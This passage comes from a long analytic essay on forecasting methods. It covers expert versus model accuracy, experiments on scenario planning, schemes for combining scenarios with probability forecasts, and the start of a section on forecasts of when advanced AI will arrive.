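which is below zero only if $p$ is above 60%. If she puts the chance at 30%, two and a half times the usual rate, she will publish a forecast of 1.5% and the researchers will count her as having missed the recession. This can't excuse most of the misses, though. In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was for about 3% growth, close to the forecast for any other year. Forecasters began to lower their figures around the middle of that year, but by much too little.

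### Where models beat experts

Models have a much better record on ordinary questions. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders came from a larger project in which he collected 27,500 forecasts from almost 300 experts. Harford (2014), in *How to see into the future*, says Tetlock waited 18 years for the results, which he published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

The questions typically offered three outcomes. For example, an expert might give probabilities for a country's growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that the experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Simple rules that extended the recent past beat the experts, and statistical models that predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables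 beat them by far more.

Collins partly defends the experts, arguing that they had little at stake in the survey and probably made many judgements without much thought. He also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Tetlock's questions were hard and didn't include absurd answers that an expert could have ruled out.

As Wack warned, though, a rule that predicts more of the same is usually right but misses every major shift, so the models' greater accuracy doesn't show that they would predict breaks better than the experts. But a planner who replaces a trend line with expert judgement will probably get worse forecasts on ordinary questions.

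### Technology and energy

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked at nine characteristics of old technology forecasts. The study was part of a project that analysed about 300 forecasts for the US Defense Department. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

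Experts did have one advantage, since the events they predicted were the most likely to have happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are better at judging whether something will occur. This fits the idea that a forecaster can know what is coming without knowing the date. But the result may overstate the experts' skill, because an event that happens long after its predicted date still counts as having happened.

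Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later led *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which also covered population, the economy, energy and the environment. The study compared 435 forecasts looking at least ten years ahead with what happened. The forecasts came from documents published between 1964 and 2000. If the forecaster gave a range, the forecast succeeded if the event came within it. Otherwise, the event had to come within 30% of the predicted waiting time, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

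| Method | Successful forecasts |
|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 (48%) |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 (16%) |

Trend lines did better than scenarios, but the study is weak evidence about the methods themselves. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, which may have been unusually inaccurate. About half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, and economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%. The gap between models and scenarios is also small enough to be due to chance. Mullins accepted only forecasts with a clear time frame, so her figure for scenarios doesn't cover undated ones.

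Fye and colleagues found that longer forecasts were less accurate, but Mullins did not. In Mullins's study, forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time and ten-year forecasts 34%. This may be because the success rule allows a thirty-year forecast to be nine years late.

The subject of a forecast can matter more than the method. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener made all of these forecasts for the same book, so the difference probably lies in the technologies. Computing improved steadily for decades, which made it easier to forecast by almost any method.

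Energy has been harder to forecast. Mullins counted 10 of 32 energy forecasts as successes. New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) describes a 2002 review of long-term American energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980. The review found that forecasters often underestimated surprises that their models left out, including how much more efficiently people would use energy after the 1970s oil embargoes.

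A fixed ratio in a model is enough to cause this error. Suppose a modeller assumes, from years of cheap oil, that energy use grows as fast as the economy. If she correctly forecasts that the economy will grow by 3% a year, she will forecast an 81% increase in energy use over twenty years. But if higher prices lead people to save energy, and energy use grows by only 1% a year, the actual increase will be 22%.

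### Models that contain a break

Van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt checked 22 studies, and none of the model-based ones included a discontinuity. Equations can produce one, though, as they did for the overfished stock. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned about the world's future. Its computer model linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. When the model assumed that people carried on as before, population and industry grew for decades, depleted the resources they depended on, and collapsed within about a century.

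A much simpler model shows where the collapse comes from. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of a resource that it can't replace, uses 10 units in the first year, and increases its use by 3% a year. The resource runs out after about 47 years. Doubling the stock to 2,000 units delays this by only about 19 years. The modeller can therefore be fairly confident that growth will stop if nothing changes, but she can't say when without knowing the size of the stock. Her assumption that nothing changes may also be wrong, since people could find a substitute or use less as the price rises.

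Data from before the break don't help much either. Use of the resource is exactly the same for the first 47 years in both cases, and in a third case where the resource never runs out. Mullins could check three forecasts from *The Limits to Growth* and judged two successful. That is a good score, but a model can track the growth years well and still be wrong about a collapse.

Economists also use regime-switching models, in which the economy moves between states such as expansion and recession, each with its own average growth. After a switch, forecasters can use the model to identify the new state from the data and stop predicting a return to the old average. But if growth averages 3% in expansions and is 5 percentage points lower in recessions, and the chance of entering a recession is a constant 10% a year, the model will forecast 3 − 5 × 0.1 = 2.5% growth in every year of an expansion.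 Like a base rate, that forecast gives no warning of any particular recession.

A model can warn of a break only if it includes an indicator that changes beforehand, such as reserves that fall before a currency crisis. Models built around such indicators are called early-warning models. Their main difficulty is that even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when breaks are rare.

Suppose, for example, that civil war breaks out each year in 1% of countries that have been at peace for decades and in 20% of those that have only just stopped fighting. An early-warning model flags 80% of the countries where war is about to break out and 5% of the others. These invented figures give the following results for 1,000 cases of each kind.

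| | Wars | Wars with a warning | False alarms | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long at peace | 10 | 8 | about 50 | 86% |
| Recently at war | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |

The model tells the cases apart equally well in both groups, but its warnings are much less reliable for peaceful countries. In practice it would probably also be worse at telling cases apart in those countries, because a recent war is one of the clearest warning signs. A researcher who pooled the two groups would report that the model had warned of 168 of the 210 wars and that only about a third of its warnings were false. These figures would be very little evidence of whether the model could predict a war in a country where nobody expects one.

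A model can still be useful when 86% of its warnings are false alarms. About one warning in seven is right, so a government should act on the warnings if acting costs less than a seventh of what it would save when war is coming. Sending a mediator may pass that test, but sending an army probably would not.

### Putting both methods to the same breaks

Average errors can hide how forecasts perform when trends break. *Systematic errors in growth expectations over the business cycle* cites research finding that staff at the US Federal Reserve overestimated growth during recessions and underestimated it during expansions. These errors cancelled out when researchers didn't separate recessions from expansions, so the forecasts looked unbiased.

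Scoring forecasters only on the trends that break makes alarmists look good. Suppose ten of 100 trends will break. One forecaster uses the base rate and gives every trend a 10% chance of breaking. An expert gives 20 of the trends a 60% chance and the other 80 a 5% chance, and five trends in each group break. An alarmist gives every trend a 90% chance. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

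| Forecaster | All 100 trends | Only the ten that broke |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Expert | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Alarmist | 1.46 | 0.02 |

The expert loses to the base rate overall, as Tetlock's experts lost to simple rules. But she does know something, since a quarter of the trends she warned about broke, compared with a tenth of all trends. She was too confident, which you couldn't tell from her score on the ten breaks alone. If she had said 25% instead of 60%, she would have scored 0.17 and beaten the base rate.

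A fair comparison would therefore give modellers and scenario writers the same information and the same list of possible breaks, most of which would not happen, and ask both for the probability of each break by the same dates. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that past exercises rarely had several people or methods compete on the same questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for Mullins's study but is not convinced by the "random guess" baseline that she and Fye's team used.

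Without such comparisons, the failures of quantitative models are weak evidence for qualitative scenarios. Scenario writers might have included more of the recessions that economists missed, but they could also have described false recessions in any of the 1,153 other years.

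## Experiments on whether scenario writing improves forecasts

Experiments in which people make forecasts with and without scenarios can fill part of this gap, but researchers have run very few. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) report that researchers have tested the effectiveness of few scenario methods. One reason is that many management scholars distrust experiments. Mintzberg objected in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues agree that the effect of a scenario exercise probably comes from many steps together, but they think researchers can still learn something by testing the steps separately.

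For forecasting, the step that matters most is imagining several futures in detail.

### Experts who imagined the break-up of Canada

Tetlock tested this step on some of the experts in his *Expert Political Judgment* project. He first asked them simply whether Canada would break up. Then he divided the possible futures into many smaller scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The scenarios combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. He ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy.

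Collins reports that the experts' probabilities added up to 1.0 on the simple question, as they should, but to an average of 1.58 on the detailed scenarios. Econlib (2006) gives the same total and quotes Tetlock's explanation. An expert considering one scenario pictures Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. The story is vivid and each step is plausible, so she finds it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. She judges each scenario by how easily she can imagine it, so she gives each one too high a probability and the total exceeds 1.0.

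Tversky and Kahneman had warned that people underestimate the chance of a sudden change when they imagine only one way it could happen. Tetlock's experts, who had many ways to consider, overestimated the chance.

The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, did worst, with probabilities that added up to 2.09. Foxes were otherwise better forecasters than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, the inflation was also greater for specialists than for educated non-specialists, and for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

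An expert whose estimates total 158% can easily correct the total by dividing each one by 1.58. This restores her original forecast if she inflated all her estimates by the same proportion, so it matters whether she inflated scenarios of change more than scenarios of no change. The table shows what happens if she did. Its figures are invented, except for the 158% total.

| Outcome | First estimate | Sum of its branches | After dividing by 1.58 |
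|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec stays | 80% | 98% | 62% |
| Quebec leaves | 20% | 60% | 38% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Her final forecast is coherent, but she has nearly doubled her estimate of the chance of a break without learning anything new about Canada. Because Quebec stayed, her Brier score worsens from 0.08 to 0.29.

LeCompte writes that when the experts had to face their inconsistent totals, hedgehogs mostly went back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise. Collins reports that this brought the foxes' accuracy down to the hedgehogs' level, but LeCompte says there is only limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate.

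The caution is justified, because the loss of accuracy depends on what happened to Canada. In the referendum of October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. If Quebec had left, the exercise would have improved the score of the expert in the table from 1.28 to 0.77, and people might now cite it as proof that scenarios work. On average, moving from 20% to 38% improves her score only if the true chance of Quebec leaving was above 29%, halfway between the two, and nobody knows what that chance was. The total of 158% is a mistake whatever happened, though, and LeCompte reports that the experts in Tetlock's project generally gave change too high a probability to begin with, so an exercise that raises it further would probably make their forecasts worse.

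Tetlock's exercise differed from intuitive-logics scenario planning, in which a group usually writes about four stories and gives none of them a probability. But people who read four vivid stories may still come away thinking that each is quite likely. Unless someone asks them for numbers, nobody will notice if their probabilities add up to more than 100%.

The exercises did clearly help with one problem, which is that experts tended to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. LeCompte reports that scenario exercises about past conditions partly corrected these memories. Writing the forecast down with a date would correct them more reliably.

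### A 45-minute course

Tetlock later helped run a much larger experiment in the tournament that also supplied the forecasts for the study of precision. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to no training, scenario training or probability training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). In each group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts, and some worked in teams.

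Each course took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to look for base rates, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees, which lay out how one event could lead to others. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, scenario training also covered driving forces, hidden assumptions, and best and worst cases, so part of it would have been familiar to Shell's planners.

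Eighty-five questions closed in the first year. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more:

- Scenario training beat no training, with $t = 3.25$. (The $t$ statistic is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and chance alone would produce one this large only about once in a thousand experiments.)
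- Probability training beat scenario training, with $t = 2.23$ and $p = 0.026$, so chance would produce a gap this large about once in forty.

The next table shows average Brier scores, grouped by when people made their forecasts, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Each figure is the simple average of the scores for the three ways of working.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
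|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Nearly all the benefit of scenario training appears in the first week. In the last week, teams with scenario training scored slightly worse, 0.24 against 0.22. Perhaps imagining possibilities helps most before there is much news to go on, which would be encouraging for using scenarios to forecast the distant future. But the researchers didn't test this pattern separately, and it could be due to chance.

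This is the best evidence that scenario training can improve forecasts, but we can learn little from it about undated stories, because every question had a closing date and everyone answered in percentages. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. The course also taught people to avoid writing incoherent scenarios and to avoid two mistakes that Tetlock's experts had made: predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The results therefore don't conflict with Tetlock's.

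The experiment also can't separate the effect of imagining futures from the effect of those warnings. People might have improved just as much if the course had only told them to make their probabilities add up. A fourth group that received only the warnings would have helped settle this.

The researchers also did not repeat the test. In the second year they kept only the most effective methods, dropped scenario training, and reassigned the people who had taken it to probability training or no training. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) used four years of tournaments to test a course in avoiding common biases, but the comparison between scenario training and no training comes from the first year's 85 questions.

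One of those questions was about a rare event, a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, to everyone's surprise, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone, scoring 1.44 and 1.31 respectively, which correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. So forecasters who are better on average can do worse on surprises. The trained teams didn't necessarily judge badly, though, since Mellers and colleagues describe the killing as an event that could easily have turned out otherwise.

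### Confidence and flexible plans

Other experiments measured how confident people were in their forecasts, without checking whether they were right. In Schoemaker's 1993 experiment, business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share, giving a range for each. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges, indicating less confidence. In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 experiment, by contrast, psychology students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group in their 50-year forecasts of matters such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago.

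Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, offer two possible explanations: Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about the subjects of their forecasts. The lack of a control group is a serious weakness, because students might have widened their ranges after any discussion of what could go wrong.

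Widening a range can improve or worsen its score. A common scoring rule for ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it, so lower scores are better. Suppose a student first expects a profit margin between 8% and 12%, then widens this to between 5% and 14% after a scenario exercise. The change worsens her score from 4 to 9 if the margin turns out to be 10%, but improves it from 24 to 9 if the margin is 7%. The exercise therefore helps her if her original ranges miss often enough, as overconfident people's ranges commonly do.

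Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts instead of students, in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies. The experts, including company heads, transport executives and government planners, judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next thirty years. Each expert answered a questionnaire, studied one of three or four scenarios in a group, and answered it again. They then heard how the other groups had judged the proposals in their scenarios, and answered a third time.

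In the first two workshops, seeing several scenarios changed most of the answers but not overall confidence. At a port, for example, 198 of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. If scenarios reduced overconfidence in general, this average should have fallen.

The results after a single scenario are more worrying, because experts tended to change their judgements to suit the scenario they had received. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the scenario an expert received was no evidence of which future was more likely. At the port, when a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, and when it had found the investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable. Some of this may reflect a wish to be consistent, since the same experts had just voted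 on what was useful in that scenario. Still, planners who each read only one scenario could end up favouring different investments depending on which one they read.

In the third workshop, 27 experts were asked how a federal agency should invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, which was the least flexible, to setting aside money for later decisions.

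| Choice | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second most flexible option | 12% | 23% |
| Money set aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This result is what people who defend scenarios as preparation would hope to see, because a planner who can't date a change can still avoid commitments that would be expensive to reverse. But the study had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice for their actual planning. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible, so a day of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. And the statistical test treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so it overstates how certain the result is.

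Flexibility also has drawbacks, since an agency that waits may pay more for land or leave a port congested for years. Phadnis and colleagues didn't measure whether the flexible choices turned out better. They argue that outcomes depend on too many other things to be used to judge a planning process. This is a good reason not to judge the process by one agency's results, but the other influences would tend to average out if researchers randomly assigned enough agencies to use scenarios or not.

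### Who gains from imagining more

These results are mostly consistent if scenarios lead people to take more outcomes seriously. This helps people who had been too sure of one outcome. Forecasters in the 2014 experiment were overconfident with or without training, but less so with it. It can worsen the forecasts of people who already consider many outcomes, as it did for Tetlock's foxes.

A scenario exercise that raises probability estimates can therefore improve some forecasts and worsen others. About 12% of the years in An and colleagues' study of growth forecasts were recessions. An economist who gives every year a 2% chance of recession would be more accurate if the exercise moved her to 10%, but one who already says 15% would be less accurate if it moved her to 30%.

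The people who most need to reconsider their forecasts may be the ones who resist doing so. Tetlock's hedgehogs mostly returned to their original forecasts. In the transport workshops, the experts who were most certain beforehand changed about 36% of their judgements after studying one scenario, compared with roughly 70% or more for the others. Some of that gap arises because people who are already certain can't become more certain. But a company workshop meant to reduce overconfidence could still mainly change the minds of the more open-minded staff.

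None of these experiments scored scenario users' forecasts of a large, sudden change that actually happened. The break-up of Canada would have been one, but it didn't happen. The tournament's questions covered months, and Mellers and colleagues didn't report separate results for lasting breaks in trend. The students' and transport experts' forecasts weren't scored against outcomes. The experiments show that scenarios can change forecasts, and that a course combining scenarios with rules of probability can improve short-term forecasts. They don't show whether writing scenarios helps anyone foresee sudden change.

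## Proposals to combine scenarios with probability forecasts

Scenario writers could describe possible futures, and probability forecasters could answer dated questions to find out which of those futures is becoming more likely.

Planners have long disagreed about whether to use probabilities with scenarios. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recalls that the first scenario planners at the research institute SRI International and the Global Business Network rejected probabilities as firmly as Shell's planners did, though other planners accept them.

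### Question clusters

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock made the best-known proposal for combining scenarios with probability forecasts. They think scenarios cover too much of the future to guide policy, while forecasts cover too little. For example, RAND researchers wrote four scenarios for China in 2050, called "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". These cover rise, fall and nearly everything in between, so they give a government little help in choosing a policy. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a clash with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by 31 December, but the government wants to know how far China will threaten its interests over decades.

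Scoblic and Tetlock add that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away. (Tetlock's later results on nuclear weapons suggest that some subjects are easier.) They therefore propose question clusters, which are sets of near-term resolvable questions whose answers would make one scenario more or less likely than the others. Their cluster for "Triumphant China" includes these three:

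- Will China control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, on 31 December 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's global television network have more weekly viewers than Voice of America among African audiences?

A resolvable question isn't always a good signpost for a scenario. China could dominate the world in 2050 without its economy growing by more than 10% in 2023, so growth below that level would be very weak evidence about whether it will dominate.

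In the early 1960s, American intelligence agencies used lists of warning signs, such as large troop manoeuvres that might come before an attack. Scoblic and Tetlock think clusters of forecasting questions would work better. Precise wording prevents arguments about what counts as "large", and questions that could disprove a scenario make it harder for analysts to see only what they expect. Forecasts can also give a warning before the event, for example if the estimated chance of China taking Taiwan rises from 10% to 20%.

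### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, turned this idea into a procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. A company treasurer could use it, for example, to decide whether to insure against the end of a currency peg.

1. **Scoping.** The team agrees on the issue, the people involved and the period. Here the treasurer wants to know about the next three years.
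2. **Scenarios and questions.** The team writes scenarios in the usual way, including one in which the peg breaks. It divides each scenario into drivers, such as falling confidence in the government, and then into signals, which are events or measurements that show how a driver is moving. A drop in the central bank's reserves could be one. The team rewrites the signals as resolvable questions and keeps those with the highest value of information, a measure of how much an answer would improve the decision.
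3. **A forecasting map.** The team arranges the questions under their signals and drivers and decides which to ask first.
4. **Feeding the answers back.** Forecasters give probabilities and reasons, and the team uses them to revise the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way, the team reconsiders its assumptions.
5. **Briefing and repetition.** The team briefs the treasurer in time for her next planning round, and then starts again.

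In RAND's military example of the second step, an official asks how NATO should position its forces in Poland. Analysts turn this into the question of how likely Russia is to invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027, and then ask how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends.

### How much a signal should change a forecast

Suppose the treasurer's team gives the peg a 10% chance of breaking within three years. It thinks there is a 60% chance that reserves will fall by a quarter this year if the peg is going to break, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If reserves do fall that far, the chance of a break becomes

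$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.06}{0.24} = 25\%.$$

The signal is three times as likely before a break as when the peg holds, but even after the signal, the peg will probably hold. If reserves don't fall that far, the chance of a break drops to 0.04/0.76, or about 5%.

The team learns nothing from some signals. For example, a finance minister will usually promise to defend a currency peg whether or not it is about to break. If the chance of a break is 10% beforehand, and the chance of a promise is 90% in both cases, the chance of a break after a promise is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.81), which is still 10%.

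The team can also update its estimate as forecasts change during the year. It started with a 24% chance that reserves would fall by a quarter. If forecasters raise this to 50%, the chance of a break becomes 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 15%. This assumes that a break is still 25% likely if reserves fall that far and 5% likely if they don't. If forecasters expect the fall only because the central bank is about to repay a loan, the team should raise its estimate by less.

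Suppose a break would cost the company $10 million and full insurance costs $1.5 million. At a 10% chance of a break, the expected loss is $1 million, so the treasurer doesn't insure. If reserves fall, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million and insurance saves her $1 million on average. Reserves have a 24% chance of falling, so the answer to the question is worth $240,000 to her. The table compares this question with two others.

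| Will this happen this year? | Chance if the peg will break | Chance if it will hold | Chance of a break after a "yes" | Value to the treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves fall by a quarter | 60% | 20% | 25% | $240,000 |
| The government bans savers from moving money abroad | 10% | 1% | 53% | about $72,000 |
| The finance minister promises to defend the peg | 90% | 90% | 10% | $0 |

A ban is much stronger evidence than falling reserves, but it is so rare that the question about it is worth less. The order depends on the decision, though. If insurance cost $3 million, the treasurer wouldn't buy it even after reserves fell, so the question about reserves would be worth nothing and the one about a ban would be worth about $43,000. These figures assume she can still buy insurance at the old price after the signal appears. An insurer who reads the same news would charge more, which is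 a good reason to want forecasts early.

Combining signals is harder. Suppose a rush by savers to buy dollars also has a 60% chance before a break and a 20% chance otherwise. If the signals are independent of each other in both cases, seeing both raises the chance of a break to 50%. But if reserves fall only because savers are buying dollars, the second signal adds nothing and the chance stays at 25%. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) warns that such dependencies can quickly make scenario probabilities inaccurate. It also quotes Britain's National Grid, which gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

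The calculation requires an event that either happens or doesn't, but scenarios often aren't defined that way. In *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, Scoblic (2021) says they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. China could be both "triumphant" and "ascendant", for instance. A team has to define each scenario more precisely before giving it a probability, as the treasurer's team did by asking whether the peg would break within three years.

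### The Foretell pilot

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of question clusters on a forecasting site called Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe three scenarios for 2025:

- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions between the United States and China fall and the American AI industry booms.
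- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions rise and the industry booms.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise and the industry declines.

The researchers divided the scenarios into predictors and found measures for each. For tensions, they used trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. They then compared forecasts from Foretell's users, mostly graduate students, with projections of past trends. The users expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a "trend departure" of 0.9. The average trend departure for the four measures of tension was 0.6.

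Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. But the largest departure by far, 5.2, was for remote work in technology, and it favoured Virtually Integrated. Adding up the departures with equal weights would have put that scenario first. The researchers chose not to add them up, because with so few measurements this would have magnified errors. That was sensible, but it means that the ranking depended largely on their own judgement. A trend departure measures only how surprising a forecast is. To update a scenario's probability, they would also have needed to estimate how likely each result was under each scenario.

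The early forecasts were fairly accurate. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* covers the first 16 measurements to resolve. The users' average error was 0.34 on the trend-departure scale, compared with about 0.55 for the projections. They did better than the projections on eight measurements, worse on three and equally well on five. For trade in 2020, they forecast $510 billion, the projection was $635 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion.

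However, the users expected the US Defense Department's spending on AI to be well above its trend, and it was below the trend. Rising spending was one of the two predictors that Page and colleagues had cited against Virtually Integrated, so the spending forecast had moved their judgment in the wrong direction. CSET also cautions that the sample is small and that some questions stayed open to forecasts during the period they covered.

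### Objections

The journal *Foresight* reprinted Scoblic and Tetlock's article in 2021 with six commentaries. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) report that several commentators doubted that scenarios and probability forecasts could be combined under deep uncertainty. These commentators relied on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know how often each outcome occurs, and uncertainty, where they don't. Scoblic treats risk and uncertainty as ends of a continuum.

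The objection applies more to the link between the near-term questions and the scenarios than to the questions themselves. Forecasters can practise on questions about reserves and learn from their scores. But if no comparable peg has ever broken, the 60% chance of seeing reserves fall before a break is a guess. At 60%, the signal should raise the chance of a break to 25%, but if the true figure is 30%, it should raise it only to 14%, and if it is 90%, to 33%. A team can reasonably use the method with such a range, as long as it doesn't report 25% as a measured figure.

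A break may also come without any of the chosen signals. According to the CIA's *Limits of Prediction*, intelligence analysts extrapolate well from the present, but even the most experienced do little better than chance at forecasting a break from the norm. People are also poor at noticing which current events matter. Axios' *A new science of prediction* points out that no journalist wrote about the 2012 paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR when it came out. Scoblic and Tetlock accept that analysts misjudge signposts, and they recommend a diverse set of questions, but a diverse set doesn't help if nobody thinks of the right question.

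Missing signals can make a team too confident that nothing will happen. Suppose the treasurer's team follows four independent signals, each with a 60% chance of appearing before a break and a 20% chance otherwise. If none appears, the team's estimate of the chance of a break falls from 10% to 0.7%. But if this break would come without warning, the signals are no more likely before it than at other times, and the estimate should stay at 10%. An opponent may also hide the signals, as Egypt did before the 1973 war.

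Dividing scenarios into parts can also inflate their probabilities, as it did for Tetlock's experts on Canada, so a team has to check that its probabilities add up to 100%.

Even then, forecasters track only the scenarios on the list. Page and colleagues left out a fourth scenario, in which tensions fall and the AI industry declines, because experts thought it unlikely, so no cluster of questions could show that it was becoming more likely. Larger problems have far more possible outcomes. *Polyscene* (2026) describes a model of conflict between pairs of countries with $2^{15}$, or 32,768, combinations of wars. Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, suggest adding devil's advocates to scenario planning. This could add scenarios to the list, but the list would still be incomplete.

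A team can partly protect itself by giving "none of these" its own probability. Suppose it starts at 5%, and every listed scenario gives some event a 2% chance, while the team thinks the event would have a 30% chance if the list were wrong. If the event happens, the probability of "none of these" rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.3}{0.05 \times 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 44\%.$$

The team still wouldn't know what was coming, but it would know that it needed new scenarios.

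### Whether the combination works better

No published test appears to show that the combined method forecasts better than scenarios or probability forecasts alone. CSET compared Foretell's forecasters with trend lines but had no group that answered the same questions without scenarios, so the results can't show whether the scenarios helped. Mellers and colleagues had no group that took both the scenario course and the probability course.

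Experiments on a simpler combination are not very encouraging. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, describes a study in which people made their own forecasts of mobile phone sales after seeing past sales and a model's forecasts. Those who also read optimistic scenarios made forecasts that differed more from the model's. The survey finds that, across such experiments, scenarios improve accuracy only in some circumstances.

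RAND ran a forecasting site, a successor to Foretell, from 2024 to 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive preserves 298 scored questions, with their answers and a record of how the crowd's forecasts changed. The scores measure how well people predicted the signals, but not whether the signals pointed to the right scenario. Foretell's scenarios were for 2025, so researchers could now check which came closest to what happened and whether the early forecasts had favoured it. That would be only one trial, and none of the three scenarios was mainly about a sudden break.

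## Forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

People have forecast the arrival of advanced AI with undated arguments, numerical models, dated stories and probabilities. Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. People don't agree that AGI has arrived, so nobody can score the predicted arrival dates yet. But some forecasters also described the years before AGI, and readers can check those parts.

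### An argument without a date

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people will never get a clear, shared signal that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room of students. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks that AI progress will produce warning signs but no equivalent of the alarm, because sceptics can always say that the latest task turned out to be easier than people had thought. He thinks this explanation was partly true of chess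 when a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Yudkowsky also argues that even leading experts can't tell when a breakthrough is close. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concludes that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments confidently more than a year or two ahead.

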